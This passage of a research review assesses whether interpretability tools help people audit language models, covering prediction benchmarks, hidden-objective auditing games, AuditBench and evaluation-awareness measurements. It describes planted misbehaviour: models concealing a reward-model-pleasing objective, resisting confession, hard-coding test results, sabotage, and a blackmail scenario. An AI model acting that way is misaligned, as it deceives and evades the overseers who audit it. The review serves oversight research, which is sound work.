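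*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported a more favourable result. Models' explanations of their own decisions raised other models' accuracy in predicting those decisions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The models in that study classified tables of facts, a task where a model can state a criterion that applies directly to the next case. CHIVE's behaviours are odd mistakes in long, messy conversations, and a stated cause may not cover the edit in question. Both results can be right, and a tool's uplift on one kind of task is weak evidence about its uplift on the other.

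In the study by Bazzani and Mossing, NLA explanations helped Qwen3 8B answer questions about documents, while an NLA for Qwen3 8B didn't help Opus predict Qwen3 8B's behaviour. The same dependence on the reader may explain this, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anyone who reports uplift for a language model should preferably test both a weaker and a stronger reader.

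### The limits of the test

The readers in CHIVE could look at activations but not change them. If they had been able to edit the prompt, they could have run the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict, and steering the model would have come close to that. The restriction is fair, but it excludes the experiments that best test causes. A reader who found a suspicious claim in an NLA explanation could not edit the claim and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

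It is also unclear how high a perfect tool could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues looked for extra information inside the model by training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. A model with useful access to its own internal state should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does after the same training, but the results showed no such advantage. The trained models only roughly matched Opus reading the transcript.

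*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) found the opposite, also using CHIVE-style questions. It trained Qwen3.6 27B to act in a separate role, the observer, and answer questions about its own conduct. The observer detected behaviours such as flattery and lying with an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable outside model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models given the same training as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

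That gap suggests that the model contains useful information that a transcript doesn't reveal. But the two larger models may have learned the task badly, since they also scored below the untrained Qwen, which reached 0.776 when answering direct questions about what it had done. The tests covered one model, which had to detect misconduct, whereas CHIVE's questions are about the effects of edits. It is still unclear whether tools can extract the extra information and turn it into an explanation.

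CHIVE is also limited to causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. In a comment on the forum version, Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, calls CHIVE a fair test and counts the result as evidence against the tools' usefulness. But he expects the tools to be most valuable where experiments on the prompt are hard. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested. To check this with prompts alone, researchers would need a scenario in which the model could seriously hurt someone and doesn't suspect a test, and it is hard to make such a scenario realistic enough.

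Companies already use these tools for such questions in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. One card stated that a model viewed bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This claim about the model's belief reassures people only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief, which is a counterfactual prediction of the kind CHIVE tests. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until experiments confirm them. They note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what someone could learn from the transcript.

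The tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. CHIVE does not test this because it supplies the hypothesis. A test would need to compare the tools' suggestions with guesses made without them, since language models could often guess the causes in Anthropic's published case studies from a description of the behaviour.

No person took part in any of these experiments, and it is unclear from the results which of the language models a person would most resemble as a reader. Someone who overlooks the word "xqc" in a list of tool settings could gain more from a hint than Opus does, but may also be quicker to believe a story about famous streamers. CHIVE's prompts are at most about 8,000 characters long, so a person could read one in a few minutes. If a transcript ran to several hundred pages, an explanation that saved someone from reading it could be valuable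 even if it gave no uplift to a reader who had read the whole transcript.

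## Finding the fault: auditing and debugging tasks

In a prediction task, the reader judges whether a proposed cause is right, but someone who audits or debugs a model has to come up with the cause. If the shop's assistant keeps refusing refunds it should grant, the owner may not think of presents. An explanation that mentions them could be valuable, even if the owner then has to test the idea on other messages.

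Some researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often investigators find it. Others apply their tools to faults that arose by accident and look for independent evidence that the diagnosis is right. Researchers know the correct diagnosis for a planted fault, but it may be easier to find than a natural one.

### People looking for bugs in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers with known defects, such as wrong labels in the training data or a background that gave away the answer. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. They saw a model's predictions with heat maps of the pixels that influenced those predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The heat maps did not enable them to identify the defective models,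 and they relied mostly on the predictions instead.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature of the images. Heat maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing this when the user didn't know which feature to look for, especially if the feature was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heat maps could also suggest that a model relied on such a feature when it did not, so a fair test has to count false alarms as well as faults found.

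### Human teams and a hidden objective

For language models, the usual test is the auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The score is the share of investigations that succeed, and a tool's uplift is the change in that share when investigators have the tool.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing explanation tools with human auditors. The model they audited had dozens of odd habits, all caused by an objective of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe its training. The model first learned from documents about an invented study, supposedly by Oxford researchers, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models share.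 Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. They used SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

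This result shows that people can win such a game, but it doesn't isolate the value of the explanations. The teams that could use SAEs could also search the training data, and with only four teams, differences in skill could explain much of the outcome. The game is also hard to repeat because each run needs players who don't know the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with agents, language models that use tools over many steps. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with an SAE trained on data without those documents. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as an indirect way of searching the training data.

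*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Including harmless models is a good check for false alarms. But the sabotaging models weren't trained to hide what they did, and the test evaluated the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

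### An auditor with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the same game with an NLA. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It then submitted a report on the root cause and any odd behaviors it had found.

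Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won only if it established that the target knew its habits were documented biases of reward models, for example by naming the Oxford study. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version of the grader had undervalued it. The clause seems reasonable, but it can only favour tools that read the model's internals.

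The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that excluded the documents about the invented study. This resembles a real audit, in which nobody knows beforehand which documents matter. Anthropic reports win rates for the condition without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the other two conditions.

| Data the auditor could search | Effect of the NLA on the win rate | Effect of the SAE |
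|---|---|---|
| None | Rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, as plain search already did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Rose | No reliable gain |

In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the whole reply and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive for adding it.

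When the auditor had no access to training data, the NLA raised its success rate by more than nine percentage points, one of the clearest benefits measured for NLA explanations. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

In this game, knowing where to look helped more than having an NLA. The documents about the Oxford study were in the pretraining text. Auditors that could search only this text often tried "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Auditors with all of the training data did worse. They seemed to assume that the problem came from later training stages and spent most of their searches there.

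The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditor found. It mainly helped connect a habit with the motive behind it. That matters to someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, but would be less useful to someone who needs a list of faults to fix.

It is unclear whether the mentions of reward models came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the invented study too. Li and colleagues found that a verbalizer can report facts from its own training that the explained model never learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training drew out knowledge the target already had. Which model supplied the knowledge may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it would matter to someone who wants to know whether the target was representing reward models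 while it wrote the recipe. One control would be to apply the same verbalizer to activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, those mentions must have come from the verbalizer.

The researchers also tracked how often explanations mentioned the hidden objective during reconstruction training. They used nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. Mentions generally increased, but they spiked about halfway through training, which the researchers can't explain. The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but never the reward model. An auditor could have seen an excellent reconstruction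 score for that later layer and still not known it was the wrong place to look.

### Good evidence and failed audits

A single target can't show whether a tool works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 targets built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One target invents citations about AI safety, another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another cheats on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. Half the targets learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

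The researchers then trained the targets not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their blog post on the project that, before this training, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught from conversations on about 9%. Some targets learned to imitate answers that revealed nothing. Others were trained with a stronger method, KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

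The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten predictions, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This scoring is generous, because an auditor could make nine wrong predictions without penalty. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
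| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that has the target continue batches of varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor received the target's responses to all of them. None of these tools read activations. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same kinds of test itself, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone.

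Tools that use the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on the corresponding targets taught from conversations. On targets with KTO training, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

Tools that read activations were sometimes very useful. One target was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. In the versions that were taught this from documents and had the weaker training, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 when SAE features about AI governance guided its questions, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two text-only tools.

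Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an auditor. In one test, a model made ten predictions from the tool's output. In another, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour checked whether individual outputs pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not make the auditor more successful, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap.

For the target that cheated on coding problems, for example, the SAE produced a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the hidden behaviour. Auditors responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the target was hard-coding the expected test results. The judge could recognise the feature as relevant because it had the answer, whereas the auditors had to find that answer among many possibilities.

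Auditors also neglected some tools and relied too heavily on others. In two-thirds of the attempts where they could have the target continue a text of their choice, they never did. Auditors with summaries of test conversations questioned the target roughly a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and many followed up irrelevant suspicions from the summaries. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because it made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and auditors wasted time investigating them.

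The same gap may affect NLAs. A grader checking whether an explanation reveals a known fact about the user knows what to look for, so a high score doesn't mean that an investigator would notice the fact among hundreds of other claims, some of them false. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as auditors improve. A person with limited time could have the same difficulties, but nobody has run the AuditBench tests with people.

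The paper did not test NLAs, but a small experiment in the forum post *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* did. It used the tests without an auditor and compared explanations of the tokens whose activations the NLA reconstructed best, the tokens it reconstructed worst, and a random selection. Strong evidence of hidden behaviours appeared most often in explanations of the worst-reconstructed tokens. When predictions were made from all of a group's explanations together, the random tokens gave the best results.

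With only five runs per target, these results are tentative. But badly reconstructed tokens might plausibly be informative, because a hidden behaviour may produce unusual activations that are hard for an NLA trained on an ordinary model to reconstruct. Discarding explanations with low reconstruction scores as a precaution could therefore remove the best evidence.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because researchers usually plant them by training a finished model further on a large amount of text about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this training changes the model's activations even on text unrelated to that subject.

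They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after the extra training, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They then added δ to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

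With this kind of evidence and five prompts to the models, an agent using GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. Without the evidence, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, the agent could not reliably identify the purpose. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so an auditor looking for a fault that arose during such training may find much less in the activations.

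In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results depend on the training method when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. A difference in results between methods would therefore be unlikely to come from the strength of the behaviour.

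Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3% of tests on models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. In most comparisons, the quirk was also among the hardest to find when it was built into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise. The oracles also had the advantage of seeing how the activations differed from those of the original model, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

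Szablewski and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit of mixing in ordinary text. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made no real difference in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones. The results are still a good reason to test a tool on several versions of each planted behaviour.

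Karvonen and colleagues use these findings to interpret their result that the tools gave no uplift for natural behaviours. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as something out of place. If the explanation of an omelette recipe mentions reward models, the auditor has an obvious clue. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so an explanation that mentions it looks ordinary.

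### Answers in the wrong language

The language-switching case is one of the few published examples in which explanations helped people trace a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the NLA explanations for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared consistently, long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

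In the Russian conversation, the model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russian, but the explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

This led the researchers to suspect the training data. They thought someone might have translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for subtle signs of a user's native language and answer in it. They searched the data and found such pairs. This strongly supports the diagnosis, though removing the pairs and retraining the model would test it more directly.

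The case does not show that the researchers needed the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model could have guessed the cause. They took four case studies from the NLA paper and described each behaviour without its cause. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predates the paper, each made ten attempts per behaviour, giving their five best hypotheses each time. Opus 4.8 judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause.

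The other behaviours were ignoring a calculator's wrong result, planning a rhyme, and "answer thrashing", in which the model keeps giving a wrong answer although its own working leads to the right one. The published cause of the thrashing was a wrong answer memorised during training. The table shows how many of the ten attempts included the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
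|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored calculator result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The first three guesses from both models usually included the right idea. Someone with a list of three plausible causes could have checked the training data for mismatched languages without using an NLA.

The check has some weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included hints. Research on planned rhymes in an earlier Claude model was also public before the NLA paper, so the models may have been trained on it. And a correct guess still needs evidence to support it. The explanations provided some by showing that the model represented Russian early in the conversation, which favors one hypothesis over others. Nobody has measured whether this evidence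 saved the researchers any time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected memorisation in the answer thrashing case before they used the NLA, so the tool did not supply the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a strong model could find an approximately correct cause for most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 guesses. On that view, investigators mainly need help choosing between hypotheses, which is what CHIVE tests. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can still usefully suggest ideas in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual.

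### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Auditors also use NLAs to check specific suspicions, such as that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

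Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA measurement changed when Claude's suspicion that it was being tested should change, because they had no way to look up what Claude believed. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the response. If a grader found awareness of a test in any of the 50 explanations, they counted the transcript as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

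They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** The measured rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its responses. Anthropic gives rates of 26% for a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The measured rate rose or fell accordingly in all six tests they tried.
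- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in every test, although some of the differences could be chance.

All three results are in the expected direction. Together they are good evidence that the explanations respond to something related to tests, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Exam questions have a recognizable style, so an NLA that only described the style of the text would also give lower rates for real conversations and rewritten prompts. Steering partly avoids this objection because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers obtained the steering direction from a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested, so adding it may put the concept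 of a test into the activations without making the model believe it is in one.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because a single explanation is enough to mark a transcript as aware. If each explanation has a probability p of being marked, and the 50 explanations are independent, the expected rate is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

The rate is already about 5% when p is 0.1%, and it rises to about 26% when p is 0.6%. These figures are only a rough guide because neighbouring explanations are unlikely to be fully independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

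The measurement can also miss suspicion that the model has stated openly. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than reading Claude's responses did. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but the suspicion was also missing from explanations of tokens right beside where it was stated. So an auditor can't treat the absence of suspicion in the explanations as evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

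Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might then notice clues it had missed while responding, or might answer dishonestly. Those are good reasons not to rely on its answer alone, but the answer would still be a useful baseline. If it let an auditor predict Claude's behaviour in a more realistic version of the test as well as the NLA explanations did, the explanations would have provided no uplift.

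## Planning a study that can show help to people

A developer of a new verbalizer may want to show that it helps people investigate language models. Recruiting people is slow, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only language models and could show that the tool isn't ready.

### From a claim to a test

The developer should first write down the claim, because the claims people commonly make for explanations need different evidence.

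| Claim | Cheapest test that could refute it | Indispensable control |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | A language model answers questions about the source text from the explanation alone | The explanation of a similar text |
| Is true | A judge checks claims against the text; for other claims, flip each one and measure the reconstruction | A reconstructor that never trained with this verbalizer |
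| Helps prediction | A reader predicts how edits to the prompt change the model's behaviour | A reader with the text only |
| Helps find faults | An investigator looks for a planted fault | An investigator with the same time and ordinary search |

For the first claim, it also helps to ask the judge the question without any explanation. Lek and colleagues use this to split their score into two parts. With p for the probability that the judge gives the right answer,

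ln(p matched / p mismatched) = ln(p matched / p none) + ln(p none / p mismatched)

Suppose p is 0.5 without an explanation, 0.7 with the matching one and 0.2 with the mismatched one. The total score is ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25, but the matching explanation contributes only ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34. Nearly three-quarters of the score comes from the mismatched explanation misleading the judge, so the total alone would overstate what the tool adds.

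The flip test can only provide evidence against a claim, because a false claim, such as the one about the teapot from Porto, could pass even with the independent reconstructor. Testing claims about what a model suspects or plans still requires an experiment on the model.

An explanation such as "Look again at who paid" might help people even if it carries no information about its activation. But the developer would then have to stop claiming that the tool reads the model's internal state, and would have to compare the tool with a fixed piece of advice.

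*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes three steps for studies with people. First, researchers estimate how much better an ideal reader could do by using all the available information than by always making the same best guess. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much. Second, they measure how much of that possible gain people already achieve without the explanation. Third, they give people the explanation and measure its effect. A gain is far from certain, since a meta-analysis of 370 studies cited in the paper found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

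An explanation computed from a model's input and output provably adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Real readers don't extract everything from what they see, and an explanation can help them only with what they miss. A small pilot that shows people only the text can therefore save a lot of money, because the main study can drop any item that nearly everyone in the pilot answers correctly.

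The pilot also helps the developer choose a language model for a trial run. The trial run should include a model whose accuracy with the text alone is close to that of the people in the pilot. If neither that model nor a weaker one is more accurate with the tool, the developer should probably improve the tool before recruiting readers.

CHIVE's claims about edited prompts would suit such a study because the correct answers are known. Anyone with access to the model could find those answers by running the edited prompt, so Karvonen and colleagues defend the test only as a proxy for questions where there is no other way to check the tool.

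### Checking a cheap score against an expensive one

Developers can't run a study with people after every change to a tool, so they have to base most decisions on a score that is quick to compute. That score can guide them only if it ranks tools in roughly the same order as a study with people would. A correlation within one training run doesn't show that it does, as these invented figures illustrate.

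| | FVE | Gain in readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, half-trained | 0.50 | 1 point |
| Tool A, finished | 0.75 | 4 points |
| Tool B, half-trained | 0.40 | 3 points |
| Tool B, finished | 0.65 | 6 points |

Readers gain more from each tool as its FVE rises. But someone choosing between the finished tools by FVE would pick A, which has the higher FVE but helps less.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared different tools in this way, training over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scoring them on eight metrics. Until then, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Some of the other metrics were closer to practical tasks. For one, the team trained a classifier that confused people's professions with their gender, then tested whether switching off a few SAE features removed the confusion.

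Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on these tasks. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and specific features at nested levels, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but scored highest on five of the eight metrics. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved, but most designs got worse at separating concepts.

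Many of the metrics also depended strongly on the number of active features, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range of active-feature counts. Explanation length could similarly distort comparisons between NLAs. The researchers also advise against combining the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

No person used the SAEs for any of these tasks, and a test that takes a lot of resources to run can still be faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, checked several of the metrics. Chanin built artificial activations from known features, so that a perfect SAE was available for comparison. At its standard setting, the test of removing a confusion scored the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on another metric, which tests whether switching off features affects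 only the intended concept, often fell as SAEs trained. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both metrics, but they had also led on others that held up better, so the main finding of *SAEBench* still stands, though with less support.

Chanin's checks would work for explanation tools too. One check is to score the same tool five times with different random seeds and calculate the standard deviation, s. Two single scores must then differ by at least about 3.9 × s for the difference to be unlikely to be noise. For the automated interpretability score, s was 0.004, so a difference below 0.016 could easily be noise.

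Another check is to train each tool more than once. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, and on several metrics a different design scored best with each seed. Different metrics gave moderately correlated rankings of very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for similar ones. A score that takes little compute may therefore be good enough to reject a bad tool but useless for choosing between two decent ones.

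Testing whether FVE predicts how much an explanation helps people would require comparing several tools. With only four, an automatic score has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the ranking from the human study exactly by luck. If a developer can test only two, the best choice is a pair on which automatic scores disagree, such as an NLA before and after training for accuracy, since that training can leave the FVE almost unchanged. If the second version helped people clearly more, FVE would be failing to measure something that matters to them.

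### The number of people

Suppose that people with only the transcript are right 74% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.8 was on CHIVE's claims, and that the developer hopes explanations will raise this to 79%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. They also want enough data for an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for gain if it is real, which they call 80% power. If all judgements are independent, each group needs

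N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives

N = 7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1659) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,120

But judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one person's results are than those of different people. If each person judges m items, the number of judgements rises to

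N × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 items per person and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,190 judgements, or 110 people. Changing one assumption at a time gives these numbers:

| Plan | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 items each, 5-point gain, ρ = 0.05 | 110 |
| 40 items each | 83 |
| 10-point gain | 25 |
| ρ = 0.22 | 291 |

Doubling the work for each person reduces the number of people needed by only a quarter. The value of ρ matters much more, and 0.05 may be too low. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people each predicted a simulated classifier's decisions on 20 test items. Among those given fully correct explanations, some became accurate while others stayed near chance, and the spread of their scores implies a ρ of about 0.22. In the group given the least correct explanations, where most people were near chance,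 ρ was about 0.01. The benefit of an explanation is therefore harder to detect when it helps only some readers.

A pilot study can provide a better value. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to data from a 57-person pilot, used it to simulate studies with up to 500 people, and chose a sample size of 300. Simulation can also account for some questions being harder than others, which the formula ignores.

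The plan should also allow for exclusions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) needed 85 people in each of four groups and had to recruit 551 to get them. It excluded an especially large share of the group without AI support and stopped assigning people completely at random after the first 400. If careless people are more likely to be excluded from one group than from another, the people left in each group are no longer comparable.

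A prediction study of this size is affordable. If each item takes four minutes, each participant would spend 80 minutes on 20 items. At $14.70 an hour, the average pay in a recent experiment with crowd workers, 220 participants would cost about $4,300 before fees and exclusions. By comparison, generating one set of CHIVE evaluation data costs about $3,300 in Claude fees. Professional auditors would cost far more than crowd workers, but their results would be better evidence of the tool's value in real audits.

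Fault-finding is harder to study because an investigator may produce only one result, success or failure, in a whole session. If each person audits one model, a study would need 74 investigators per group, according to the formula, to detect a gain as large as the best tool's in AuditBench, from 35.5% to 58.0%. Giving each person several models to audit would reduce that number.

The developer should also decide in advance what would count as a negative result. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that mattered, and tested whether they could rule out a drop that large. With 110 people per group, the 95% confidence interval in the example extends about 3.5 points to either side of the result. A measured gain of zero would therefore rule out the five-point gain the developer hoped for, but a gain of two points would not.

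### Time and misplaced confidence

A gain in average accuracy can hide harm. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model. The model was right half the time and sometimes explained its answers. These are the results for answers without links to sources:

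| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the model was right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| People's accuracy when the model was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Confidence when the model was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Minutes per question when the model was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 |

Overall accuracy rose by about three points, but when the model was wrong, people did worse and felt more confident. With a less accurate model, the same explanations could have lowered overall accuracy.

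*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It reviews 22 studies that measured these behaviours directly, since ratings of trust don't show whether people follow the right advice. In 20 of the studies, at least some people answered alone first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Researchers can then count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. The comparison group needs the same second chance without an explanation, because people may correct themselves anyway.

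An NLA explanation rarely recommends an answer, so researchers have to decide beforehand which answer each explanation favours. Two people can do this independently and compare their choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes this kind of agreement among its measures of interpretability. If the two often disagree, the explanations are probably too vague to guide readers.

Readers should also give the probability that each answer is right. Researchers can then average the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if wrong. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.81, while one given with 0.6 adds 0.36. Readers get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Measuring only accuracy would miss the result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where adding explanations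 to an AI's predictions raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without making people more accurate.

Asking readers whether the explanations helped is a poor substitute for measuring whether they did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people rated having explanations as more helpful than having none, and reported using them almost as often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) as when it was right (55.5%). Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. Ratings may therefore be least reliable for tools that make many mistakes, such as current NLAs.

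Time matters because NLA explanations are long. Suppose a reader with the text alone takes three minutes per item and is right 74% of the time, while a reader who also has explanations takes five minutes and is right 79%. In an hour, the first reader gets about 15 items right and the second about 9. The slower reader is preferable if each mistake is serious, but not if the job is to screen thousands of transcripts. Another group, given the text alone and five minutes per item, would show whether the gain comes from the explanations or from the extra time.

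### Planting false explanations

To find out whether readers notice mistakes, researchers can include explanations they know to be false. In the case of the cracked vase, a false explanation might say that the assistant refused a refund because the vase came from abroad. Readers would then predict whether the assistant would still have refused if the brother had bought the vase locally. If an experiment has shown that it would have, a reader who predicts a refund was probably misled.

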